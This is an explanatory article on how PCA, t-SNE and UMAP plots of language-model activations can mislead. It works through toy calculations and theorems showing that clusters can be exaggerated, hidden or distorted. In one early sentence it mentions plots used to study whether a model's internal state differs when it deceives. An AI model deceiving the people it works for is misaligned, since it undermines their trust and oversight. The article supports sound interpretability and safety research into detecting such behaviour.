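# When PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots mislead research on the internals and safety of AI models

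## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP turn model activations into a picture

Dimensionality reduction converts points in a space with many dimensions into points in a space with few, usually two, so that people can plot them. Biologists use it on gene measurements from single cells, and researchers who study the internals of AI models use it on activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The three usual methods are principal component analysis (PCA), which statisticians have used since the 1930s, t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding (t-SNE), from 2008, and uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP), from 2018.

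AI safety researchers have used PCA, t-SNE and UMAP plots to support claims that a model separates true statements from false ones, that it has a characteristic persona, and that its internal state differs when it deceives. But a two-dimensional plot of activations with thousands of dimensions leaves out most of the data, and what it leaves out depends on the method. A gap between two clouds of points may come from the model, from an incidental difference between the texts, or from the plotting method. Readers need to know what each method computes to tell these causes apart.

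### Activations, and what people hope to see in them

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in successive steps called layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers, so an activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A token's activation differs from layer to layer and also depends on the text before it.

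In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMa-7B and recorded the model's state at six places in each of its 32 blocks. This produced about 25 million lists of numbers, too many to read. When the lists are plotted, the outputs of the attention components (which move information between tokens) lie apart from the outputs of the other main component (which processes each token separately) across the middle of the model.

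Besides clusters like these, researchers look for directions. A direction is a line through activation space along which the model is supposed to represent some property, so that an activation further along the line has more of it. Ning and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that properties such as tense or sentiment each have a direction, and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its property. Early evidence came from lists of numbers representing single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a result close to "queen". The hypothesis has exceptions, since some properties need more than one dimension. A model may also represent more properties than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which makes them interfere a little. Still, if truth or deceit has a direction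 and the plot includes it, truthful and deceptive text should fall on opposite sides.

### Why two dimensions are too few

On a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. In ten dimensions, eleven points can, as van der Maaten and Hinton note in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), the paper that introduced the method. By the same geometry, 4,097 points can in 4,096 dimensions. Any flat plot of those points has to place some pairs closer together than others, even though all the pairs are equally far apart in the data.

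A flat plot also has too little space for high-dimensional data. The volume within a given radius of a point grows as the radius raised to the number of dimensions, so doubling the radius multiplies the space by 4 in a plane and by 1,024 in ten dimensions. A point in ten dimensions can therefore have a great many others at a moderate distance. A plot that draws the nearest points correctly has far too little area left for the rest, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem.

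Even a plot that gives up exact distances cannot, in general, keep neighbours close and everything else far. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for typical neighbourhood patterns among n points, the number of dimensions required to do this grows at least in proportion to log n / log log n. For typical data with built-in clusters, it grows at least in proportion to log n, even when the clusters are pronounced. Both rates are slow, but with enough points the required number exceeds two, so every method of plotting such data in two dimensions loses some of the neighbourhood structure.

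### PCA

PCA finds the plane along which the points are most spread out, and projects each point perpendicularly onto it. For an example small enough to work by hand, suppose a model's activations had only three numbers per token, and a researcher recorded them for four tokens.

| Token | Activation | After centring | Position in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 4, 2.5) | (2, 1, 0.5) | (2.12, 0.71) |
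| B | (5, 5, 1.5) | (1, 2, −0.5) | (2.12, −0.71) |
| C | (2, 2, 2.5) | (−2, −1, 0.5) | (−2.12, −0.71) |
| D | (3, 1, 1.5) | (−1, −2, −0.5) | (−2.12, 0.71) |

Centring subtracts the average of the four activations, (4, 3, 2), from each one. The third column shows the results, which average to zero.

*Covariance matrix.* For every pair of coordinates, multiply the two centred values for each token and average over the tokens. The first coordinate with itself gives (4 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5, which is its variance. The first with the second gives (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, so these two tend to rise and fall together. The whole matrix is:

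```
2.5   2     0
2     2.5   0
0     0     0.25
```

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix scales without turning. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 0) gives (4.5, 4.5, 0), which is the same vector, 4.5 times as long. The factor 4.5 is the eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data along that vector. The other two eigenvectors are (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.5, and (0, 0, 1), with eigenvalue 0.25. The three eigenvectors, from largest eigenvalue to smallest, are the principal components PC1, PC2 and PC3.

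To project a token's activation onto a principal component, PCA scales the component's eigenvector to length 1, multiplies it entry by entry with the centred activation, and adds up the products. For token A on PC1, this gives (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0)/√2 = 2.12. The same calculation for PC2 gives 0.71, so A's position in the plot is (2.12, 0.71).

The eigenvalues add up to 5.25, which is the total variance. PC1 explains 4.5/5.25 of it, or 85.7 per cent, PC2 explains 9.5 per cent, and PC3, which the plot omits, explains 4.8 per cent.

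The plot keeps 95.2 per cent of the variance. It preserves the distance from A to C exactly, at 4.47, but shortens the distance from A to B from 1.73 to 1.41. A projection like this can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Two points far apart in a PCA plot are therefore at least that far apart in the original space, but two points that coincide in the plot may differ by any amount along the omitted components.

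Now suppose the third number recorded whether a token came from a true sentence, with 2.5 for true (A and C) and 1.5 for false (B and D). That number alone would separate the true sentences from the false ones perfectly, but no straight line across the plot could, because the four tokens form a rectangle with the true ones at two opposite corners and the false ones at the other two. PCA ranks directions only by variance, and a property with little variance can still matter a great deal to a model.

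Real plots usually keep a much smaller share of the variance than the toy one. In his course notes *Nonlinear dimensionality reduction*, Rudzicz applies PCA to 1,000 small images of handwritten digits, each a list of 64 numbers. PC1 has 12.2 per cent of the variance and PC2 has 9.6 per cent, so the plot omits more than three quarters of it.

How the activations are prepared also changes the plot. Ning and colleagues skip the centring step because they want the plot to show where zero lies. In the toy case, skipping it would turn the first axis to within three degrees of the line from zero to the average activation. That axis would then account for 96 per cent of the sum of squares and would mostly show how far the whole cloud is from zero. Ning and colleagues also warn that a few very long activations can obscure the structure among the others. Both models they studied produce such activations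 at the first token of a text. Rescaling every activation to the same length removes this problem but also discards any information in the lengths.

### t-SNE

t-SNE, introduced by van der Maaten and Hinton, positions points by their neighbours rather than by projecting them onto axes. It converts distances between activations into probabilities, does the same for distances in the plot, and moves the plotted points until the two sets of probabilities roughly match.

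In the original space, t-SNE centres a bell curve on each point xᵢ and computes the probability that xᵢ would pick xⱼ as its neighbour:

p(j | i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

Here ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the ordinary distance and σᵢ is the width of the curve around point i. The user sets one number, the perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width at each point that produces it. Perplexity is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i) is the entropy of the probabilities in bits. It is an effective count of neighbours. A point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. A point that gives a half to one neighbour and a quarter each to two more has an entropy of 1.5 bits and a perplexity of 2.8. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

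Each point gets its own curve width, narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones, so that all points have the same effective number of neighbours. This step removes much of the information about how tightly a group is packed, before the algorithm draws anything.

Next the algorithm averages the two directions of each pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. This guarantees that even an outlier has some influence on the layout. For the plotted points yᵢ it uses a different curve:

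qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This is a Student t-distribution, which gives t-SNE its "t" and has much heavier tails than a bell curve. Ignoring the division by the total, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 2.1 under the bell curve exp(−d²) and about 9.9 under the heavy-tailed one. Points that are moderately far apart in the data can therefore sit very far apart in the plot and still match their similarity in the data. This relieves crowding and opens up white space between groups.

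The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalises separating near neighbours much more than placing distant points together. If a pair of points has p = 0.1 in the original data and q = 0.01 in the plot, near neighbours have landed far apart, and the pair adds 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, to the loss. With the values swapped, distant points have landed close together, and the pair's term is about −0.023. t-SNE penalises this second error only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and too high a q for one pair leaves less for the others. It therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together over preserving anything else.

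The minimisation behaves like a system of springs. Two points attract each other when pᵢⱼ exceeds qᵢⱼ and repel each other when it is smaller, and all the points move a little at each step. In the original version of t-SNE, the points start in a tiny random cloud. For the first 50 of 1,000 steps, the algorithm multiplies every pᵢⱼ by 4. This "early exaggeration" pulls groups into tight clumps that can move past one another. The final arrangement is only a local minimum, so another run may give a different picture. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE plot can also have sharp clusters when the data are barely clustered.

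### UMAP

*UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) derives its method from topology and category theory, but also describes it in purely computational terms, as building a weighted graph of nearest neighbours and then laying the graph out in the plane.

To build the graph, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each point, where k is the setting n_neighbors. It then subtracts ρᵢ, the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour, from all of that point's distances and converts what remains into a weight:

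w(i → j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

The scale σᵢ is whatever value makes the k weights add up to log₂ k, which is about 3.9 for k = 15. If a point's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 10, 10.5 and 11, the raw distances differ by at most 10%, but subtracting the nearest neighbour's distance turns them into 0, 0.5 and 1. The nearest neighbour always receives the full weight of 1, whether its raw distance is 0.1 or 1,000, so every point, however isolated, gets at least one strong link.

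Point j can be one of point i's nearest neighbours even when i is not one of j's. UMAP therefore combines the weight from i to j, a, and the weight from j to i, b, into a single weight, a + b − ab. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

UMAP defines the similarity of two points at distance d in the plot as 1 / (1 + αd²ᵝ). It sets α and β so that this curve stays close to 1 up to a distance called min_dist and falls away beyond it. The published objective is a cross-entropy with one part that attracts each pair in proportion to its weight w and another that repels each pair in proportion to 1 − w. Computing the repulsion in full would be slow because almost all pairs have no link, so UMAP samples it. Each time it pulls a point toward one it is linked to, it also pushes that point away from a few others chosen at random. The default is five, according to the *UMAP API Guide* in the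 documentation of the standard software, umap-learn.

The sampling changes what UMAP optimises. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out the objective that the sampled procedure minimises on average, and found that its repulsion is far weaker than the published formula states. With 10,000 points, 15 neighbours and five samples, their expression gives a typical pair a repulsive weight of about 0.002, compared with nearly 1 in the published formula. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring. The data were already two-dimensional, so the ideal output was the input, but UMAP kept the circle and squeezed the width of the band almost to a line. Böhm, Berens and Kobak, in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), built a version that computes the full repulsion, but according to Damrich and Hamprecht its layout diverged. UMAP's good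 pictures therefore seem to depend on having weaker repulsion than its own theory specifies.

The n_neighbors setting (default 15) has more influence than min_dist (default 0.1) on what structure appears. Small values of n_neighbors preserve fine detail and tend to break the data into pieces, while large values preserve more of the broad layout. McInnes and colleagues show that with small values, UMAP plots show structure even in points scattered at random through a cube, which they compare to people seeing constellations in the stars. They regard min_dist as essentially aesthetic. It sets how tightly points can pack together, so the user partly chooses how dense a UMAP cluster looks.

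t-SNE and UMAP are closely related, although they are derived differently. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) puts both into one framework and traces UMAP's tighter clusters to its sampling scheme. It also reports earlier findings that the exact similarities each method computes between points hardly affect the picture. Both methods produce practically the same pictures when those similarities are replaced with a simple record of which points are among each other's 15 nearest neighbours.

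### The starting layout

t-SNE and UMAP improve a layout in small steps, using forces that act mainly between near neighbours. Two related groups that start on opposite sides of the plot may therefore stay apart. Kobak and Linderman tested the effect of the starting layout in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP* (2021), using 7,000 points sampled from a circle with a little noise. From a random start, t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a tangled web with several tears. Both recovered the circle when the starting layout was computed from the data, using PCA for t-SNE and eigenvectors of the neighbour graph for UMAP.

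The effect also appears in real data. On one single-cell dataset, replacing a random start with an informed one raised the correlation between original and plotted distances from 0.32 to 0.59 for t-SNE and from 0.41 to 0.70 for UMAP. UMAP had a reputation for preserving large-scale structure better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman attribute all of that advantage to default settings, because the UMAP software used an informed start by default and the t-SNE software in the comparison did not. Kobak and Berens observe in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (2019) that with a random start, the arrangement of clusters in a t-SNE plot often depends strongly on the random seed.

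### What survives in each kind of plot

PCA keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Each axis has a definite meaning because it is a fixed weighted sum of the original numbers, and the same data give the same plot apart from mirror flips. The plot leaves out any variation along the omitted components, including curved structure that doesn't fit in a flat plane. Even random walks appear as smooth curves under PCA, so a shape in the plot is not necessarily a discovery.

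t-SNE and UMAP are built to keep each point's near neighbours, and they can unroll a curved surface that PCA would flatten onto itself. In exchange they give up the meaning of the axes, and distances between separate groups become unreliable. They also lose directions. Add the same vector to several activations, and in a PCA plot all of them move by the same amount the same way. A t-SNE or UMAP plot has no such rule, so an arrow drawn from one cluster to another corresponds to no particular line in activation space.

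### Working with a direction in the full space

A researcher who suspects that a direction corresponds to some property can check without a plot, using a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that predicts the property from an activation x by computing a score w · x + b. Training on labelled examples sets the direction w and the offset b. Researchers then test the probe on new examples, because with thousands of dimensions and few examples, some direction will fit the training labels by chance.

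The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every negative example scores higher than every positive one. In the toy case above, a probe along the third coordinate has an AUROC of 1 for telling true from false. PC1 and PC2, the plot's two axes, each have an AUROC of 0.5.

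A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Steering tests whether the model uses it. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and checks whether the output changes as expected from the direction's supposed meaning.

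## Clusters that t-SNE draws in data with almost none

Bergam and colleagues use a dataset of 100 points in 100 dimensions to introduce their proof that t-SNE exaggerates clusters. The dataset's t-SNE plot has two compact clumps with a wide gap between them. But in the original space, nearly all pairs of points are the same distance apart, and a point is barely closer to the rest of its own clump than to the other one.

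They measure the discrepancy with the silhouette score. For a point i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other points in its cluster. Let b(i) be its average distance to the points of another cluster, choosing the other cluster for which this average is smallest. The silhouette of the point is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

and the score of a dataset is the average over its points. A score near 1 means that the clusters are tiny compared with the gaps between them. At 0, a point's own cluster is on average as far away as the next one, and below 0 many points are closer to some other cluster than to their own. The two clumps score 0.918 in the plot and 0.006 in the data. The Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest distance within one, drops from 3.65 in the plot to 0.998 in the data. So in the data, some pair of points from different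 clumps is closer together than some pair from the same clump.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The discrepancy comes from t-SNE's neighbour probabilities p(j | i), which are ratios of terms of the form exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is a distance from point i and σ is the width of i's curve. Add a constant C to every squared distance, and each term becomes

exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−C/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²)

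The factor exp(−C/2σ²) is the same for every j, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator and leaves the probabilities unchanged. t-SNE chooses σ using only the perplexity of these probabilities, so it chooses the same σ for both datasets. It doesn't use the original distances after this step, so the loss and forces are also identical, and the same starting layout leads to the same plot.

We can always construct points with the enlarged distances by giving each point its own axis, perpendicular to all the other axes, and moving it √(C/2) along that axis. The squared distance between any two points then grows by C/2 + C/2 = C. Multiplying all the distances by a constant also changes nothing, since each σ scales in proportion. In their conference slides, Bergam and colleagues credit the additive invariance to work from 2011 and 2014. Their own contribution is to prove its consequences.

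Suppose 100 points form two groups of 50, with a squared distance of 1 between members of the same group and 4 between members of different groups. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these values to 101 and 104.

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 4 | 104 |
| Distance within a group | 1 | 10.05 |
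| Distance between groups | 2 | 10.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Variance explained by PC1 | 61% | 2.5% |

The distances now differ by about 1.5 per cent, but the t-SNE plot is identical, so a reader cannot tell from it which column the data came from. With PCA, a sharp drop in the variance explained by PC1 would at least warn the reader.

The second dataset still contains the two groups, though. They lie √3 apart along one shared axis in both versions, and the constant only adds variation unrelated to the grouping. A silhouette score near zero therefore means that the difference between the groups is small compared with everything else that varies, not that there is none. Bergam and colleagues point out, in t-SNE's favour, that adding random noise in many dimensions raises all squared distances by roughly the same amount, so the noise need not affect the plot. When they drew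 samples from two bell-shaped clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the plot hardly changed as the distances became more uniform.

### Identical plots from different data, and the reverse

The general theorem covers any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points each. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, Bergam and colleagues prove that another dataset exists whose silhouette score is ε times the original score and whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same at every perplexity. The possible plots are all layouts at which the forces balance, including the local minima where real runs stop. A perfect plot, with two clusters shrunk to two dots and a silhouette score of 1, can therefore come from data with any score from 1 down to just above 0.

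They call the second dataset an impostor and build it by shrinking all the squared distances until the largest equals a small number, adding 1 to each, and computing coordinates that produce the result. They applied this recipe to PBMC3k, a standard dataset of 2,638 blood cells, in a preprocessed version with 50 numbers per cell. The t-SNE plots of the real cells and of the impostor are nearly indistinguishable, while a chart of the impostor's distances is almost uniform. In general, the recipe places the 2,638 points in 2,637 dimensions. Gene data already reduced to 50 dimensions could not take that form, but a language model's activations have enough dimensions for it.

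In *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, a talk on this work, Verma quizzed the audience with pairs of plots. One plot in each pair came from a well-known dataset (images of three handwritten digits, or measurements of iris flowers) and the other from a slightly perturbed regular simplex. A regular simplex is a set of points that are all the same distance apart, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron, so it has no clusters.

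Bergam and colleagues also use the simplex to prove the converse theorem. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce for n points, however different, there are two datasets that yield them and whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. To demonstrate this, they started from a simplex of 200 points, changed the squared distances by at most 1 per cent, and obtained a range of very different plots.

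These theorems establish only what can happen. Bergam and colleagues chose each perturbation to produce a particular plot, and a random perturbation of the same size may not produce clusters. Still, the theorems mean that readers cannot infer the strength of the clustering from the plot alone.

### One added point, and clusters that go missing

t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that are present. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two well-separated bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE plotted two clusters. They then added a single point at the average of the other 400, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. In the PCA plot, they remained.

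In the second column of the table above, the average of the 100 points has a squared distance of 50.7 from each of them, about half the squared distance between any two. An extra point placed at that average becomes the nearest neighbour of every other point. Researchers call such a point a hub.

Suppose the perplexity is 30. Before the addition, each point has 49 equally near neighbours in its own group. Because 49 exceeds 30, the search narrows the curve until the other group gets no probability. After the addition, the curve has to be wide enough to reach past the hub to other points. At the width that gives a perplexity of 30, the hub takes about 40 per cent of each point's probability. A member of the same group then gets only 1.28 times as much as a member of the other group, which does little to keep the groups apart.

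In the first column, the squared distance from the average to each point is 1.2, compared with 1 between points in the same group, so adding a point at the average would change little. The two datasets have identical t-SNE plots, but adding one point affects them very differently.

Bergam and colleagues also construct two datasets, one with a silhouette score of 0 for every possible grouping and another with a score of 0.42, and prove that t-SNE can produce the same plots from both after one point is added. The proof covers only a perplexity of 1, at which t-SNE considers only each point's nearest neighbour. People use far higher settings.

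They also tested the effect on representations from the language model RoBERTa, which had turned 2,225 BBC news articles into lists of 1,024 numbers. The articles came with labels for five topics. Adding 220 points, about one for every ten articles, halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot. They chose the positions to do harm, placing each point between an average of the data and ten randomly chosen articles. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) presents real datasets, with no added points, whose clear clusters t-SNE didn't show properly even after reasonable tuning.

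### Outliers

Outliers matter in safety research because the rare case may be the one a researcher is looking for. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the rest of the data by the diameter of the rest (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that, with many points, no t-SNE plot can show an outlier with a value much above 3, however extreme it is in the data. In practice, the plotted value rarely exceeded 0.2, and the outlier often landed among the other points.

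This happens because t-SNE gives each data point its own curve width but uses a single fixed curve in the plot. An outlier's curve widens until it covers enough neighbours, so its neighbour probabilities add up to 1 however remote it is. To reproduce those probabilities with the fixed curve, t-SNE has to place the outlier close to other points.

In the same paper, Bergam and colleagues sampled 5,050 card transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent transactions apart from the rest, but t-SNE mixed them in. Adding 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles slightly improved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot, but the outliers did not stand out.

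UMAP handled outliers no better than t-SNE, and tended to place them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE left them at the edge. The theorems don't cover UMAP, but it has a similar invariance. UMAP subtracts the distance to each point's nearest neighbour, so adding the same constant to every distance (rather than to every squared distance, as for t-SNE) leaves its graph unchanged.

### The proofs that t-SNE recovers clusters

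Before this work, theoretical results about t-SNE were mostly positive (six of the seven that Verma counted in the talk). Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, studied early exaggeration, the opening phase of a t-SNE run. They proved that each cluster in the data contracts exponentially fast in the plot, until its diameter reaches a limit set by how much probability its points give to other clusters. Their proof does not guarantee that two clusters end up in different places, though from a random start they are very unlikely to coincide.

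In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018), Arora, Hu and Kothari assume that squared distances within a cluster are nearly equal, with a tolerance γ, and that squared distances between clusters are larger by a factor of at least 1 + γ log n, where n is the number of points. They also assume that there are not too many clusters and that none is too small. Under these conditions, they prove that, with probability at least 99 per cent over the random start, early exaggeration yields a plot in which every point is at least twice as far from other clusters as from any member of its own.

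Both sets of theorems can be true. The earlier ones show that clustered data produces a clustered plot, and Bergam and colleagues show that a clustered plot can also come from data with almost no clusters, as measured by the silhouette score.

The two sides also mean different things by "clustered". Linderman and Steinerberger define clusters through the neighbour probabilities, which are the same for a dataset and its shifted version, so their theorem covers both or neither. Arora and colleagues compare the gap between clusters with the scatter of the distances inside them, while the silhouette score compares the gap with the distances themselves. In the second column of the table, the distances inside each group are all equal, so a gap of 3 on top of 101 is more than enough. With γ = 0.006, that dataset meets both distance conditions, even though its silhouette score is 0.015.

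This difference is large in high dimensions. For bell-shaped clusters with unit variance in d dimensions, Arora and colleagues require the centres to be only about d^(1/4) apart, up to constants and logarithmic factors, while each cluster has a radius of about d^(1/2). With 4,096 dimensions, d^(1/4) is 8 and d^(1/2) is 64. If the centres were 8 apart, squared distances between points would be about 8,192 within a cluster and 8,256 between clusters, so the distances themselves would differ by only 0.4 per cent. t-SNE's ability to find such faint groups is a strength, but it also means that readers can infer little about the size of the gap in the data from a wide gap in the plot.

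The positive results apply only to the opening phase of t-SNE, with an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, whereas common software uses a fixed factor of 12. Linderman and Steinerberger calculate that the standard settings still satisfy their conditions up to roughly 20,000 points. t-SNE missed clusters in real datasets studied by Yang, Chen and Corander, but Bergam and colleagues note that those datasets do not meet the separation conditions that Arora and colleagues require.

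In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) studied the layout with the lowest possible loss, rather than the one where a run stops. If all the points are equally far apart, that layout puts them all in the same spot. They also prove that, for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, it puts almost all of them in a tiny ball when all the curves have one fixed width. Even after zooming in, most points have a neighbour in the plot that was not close to them in the data.

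This seems to clash with the recovery proofs, so Li and Mossel tested a case to which both should apply. They drew 1,000 points from a sphere in 20 dimensions, leaving out a band around the equator so that the points formed two separate caps. t-SNE plotted the caps as two distinct clusters, as the recovery proofs suggest, but the arrangement of points within each cluster bore no visible relation to their arrangement in the data. A t-SNE plot can therefore separate two groups correctly without showing how the points within them are arranged.

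### Perplexity

Li and Mossel found that their random points did not collapse into one spot in practice, and they attribute this to perplexity. With the usual setting of 30, the curves around nearly equidistant points become so narrow that small differences in distance produce large differences in probability. Perplexity therefore determines how strongly t-SNE amplifies such differences.

The two groups of 50 in the table illustrate this. At any perplexity below 49, all of a point's probability goes to its own group. At 80, the curve has to widen to include the other group, and a member of the same group gets only about 4.3 times as much probability as a member of the other. Arora and colleagues observe a sharp change of this kind when the perplexity approaches the cluster size, and they recommend setting it to roughly the expected cluster size. That advice is hard to follow when the plot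 is meant to show whether there are clusters.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) demonstrates the effect on small artificial datasets. The most relevant has 500 points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2, the plot seems to show "dramatic clusters", although the data have none. Distances between points in such a cloud average about 14.1 and typically vary by only 1.0 (7 per cent). But at perplexity 2, t-SNE assigns most of each point's probability to the few others that happen to be slightly nearer, and it pulls these chance neighbours into clumps.

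At perplexity 30, the same 500 points fill the plot almost evenly. Wattenberg and colleagues consider this a strength of t-SNE, because points from a high-dimensional bell curve are spaced almost equally, and a projection onto two axes would wrongly show a dense centre. So t-SNE doesn't turn every cloud of noise into clusters at ordinary settings. The risk of false clusters is greatest when someone lowers the perplexity until groups appear.

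Even two clearly separate clusters in a plane need a suitable perplexity. In another of the demonstrations, t-SNE showed both clusters at perplexities from 5 to 50, though with different shapes. At 2, each cluster broke into fragments, and at 100 they merged, because the perplexity was no longer smaller than the number of points. Li and Mossel prove that once the perplexity reaches n − 1, where n is the number of points, all the neighbour probabilities are equal whatever the data, and the best layout puts every point in the same place.

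Higher perplexities within the normal range can also mislead. Wattenberg and colleagues took two groups of 75 points in 50 dimensions with the same centre, one group 50 times more tightly packed than the other. At perplexity 30, the plot correctly showed the tighter group inside the wider one. At 50, the outer group became a ring, which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure.

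Repeating a run is not a reliable check. For points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop tied in three dimensions, two of five runs at perplexity 2 gave a circle, and the other three each broke the loop in a different way. Five runs at perplexity 50 agreed with one another, but this only shows that the optimisation is stable. By the theorems above, the plots of a dataset and its impostor would agree just as well. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend looking at plots for several perplexities.

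### Are activations in the unstable range?

t-SNE is most fragile when all the points are nearly the same distance apart, and random data in many dimensions are like that. If a cloud of points varies equally and independently in m directions, its distances typically deviate from their average by a fraction of about 1/√(2m). For m = 100, that is the 7 per cent above. For 4,096 directions, as many as LLaMa-7B's activations have numbers, it is 1.1 per cent, comparable to the changes that produced the gallery of plots from the 200-point simplex.

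However, activations vary more in some directions than in others, so their effective number of dimensions may be far smaller than the number of values they contain. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe the data near a given point. Across six models whose activations have 768 to 2,048 values, the highest estimate at any layer was only about 19 to 22. If distances behaved as they do in a 20-dimensional bell-shaped cloud, they would vary by about 16 per cent, too much for the points to resemble a simplex. Even then, the plots would not be safe to read in detail, because t-SNE lost the structure inside Li and Mossel's two caps, which also lay in 20 dimensions.

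A low intrinsic dimension also doesn't determine how much the distances vary. Intrinsic dimension describes small neighbourhoods, while the spread of distances across a whole dataset depends on how the variance is divided among directions. For bell-shaped data with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the m in the formula is (Σλ)²/Σλ², which can be much larger or smaller than the intrinsic dimension. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cautions that measures of dimension need not agree and may depend on the coordinates in which a model stores its activations. Those coordinates can change without changing what the model computes.

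Hubs are the kind of point that erased two clusters in the experiment above. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary distances between language-model representations generally produce hubs that are artefacts of high dimension. But in some cases the distances were not nearly uniform, contrary to what the theory implies, so the answer probably differs between models, layers and sets of texts.

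To check a particular plot, a researcher can measure how much the distances vary relative to their average, and how often each point appears among the nearest neighbours of others. These measurements have to use the same data that t-SNE received, because many people run PCA first, which can remove much of the variation that makes distances uniform. Linderman and Steinerberger, for example, reduced data on 49,300 retinal cells to 30 components. The silhouette score of the plotted groups, computed on the full activations, then shows how much the plot exaggerates them. If the score is close to zero, the groups may still differ along a real direction, as in the table, or they may be chance neighbours, as in the random cloud at perplexity 2. A linear probe tested on new examples can distinguish these two cases if the labels don't come from the plot.

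## Distances and shapes in t-SNE and UMAP maps of language models

Even when the clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot are real, their sizes and the gaps between them can mislead. Readers may take a wide gap to mean a large difference and a big cluster to mean varied data, but gap width and cluster size depend partly on the strength of the algorithm's forces, the number of points and the starting layout.

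### What sets the sizes, the gaps and the overall shape

t-SNE and UMAP adjust their scale to the density around each point, so a tight group and a loose group with the same number of points tend to take up similar areas on the map. A cluster's area therefore mainly reflects how many points it has.

The width of the gaps between clusters depends on the balance between attraction and repulsion, which Damrich and colleagues reduced to a single constant, Z. The algorithm moves each linked pair toward a similarity in the plot proportional to Z, so a larger Z pulls linked points closer together. The researchers varied Z while plotting the same images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The clusters spread out and overlapped at low values, shrank and drew apart at higher values, and began to merge at the highest.

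For t-SNE, the normalisation constant Z is typically 50 to 100 times the number of points, n. For UMAP, it is about n²/(2m), where m is the number of points that UMAP samples for repulsion per link. With 10,000 points and m = 5, Z is 0.5 to 1 million for t-SNE and 10 million for UMAP. UMAP's larger Z explains its tighter clusters. Because UMAP's Z grows with the square of n, adding more texts to a UMAP plot should tighten its clusters even if the new texts resemble the old ones. In *ActUp* (2023), switching the normalisation was enough to turn one method's plots into the other's, and no other setting explained the difference in the gaps.

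Neither t-SNE nor UMAP has a force that keeps distant parts of the data in the right arrangement. Huang, Wang and colleagues flattened a three-dimensional model of a mammoth in *Towards a comprehensive evaluation of dimension reduction methods for transcriptomic data visualization* (2022). Both methods broke connected parts of the animal into separate clusters, and the results hardly resembled a mammoth.

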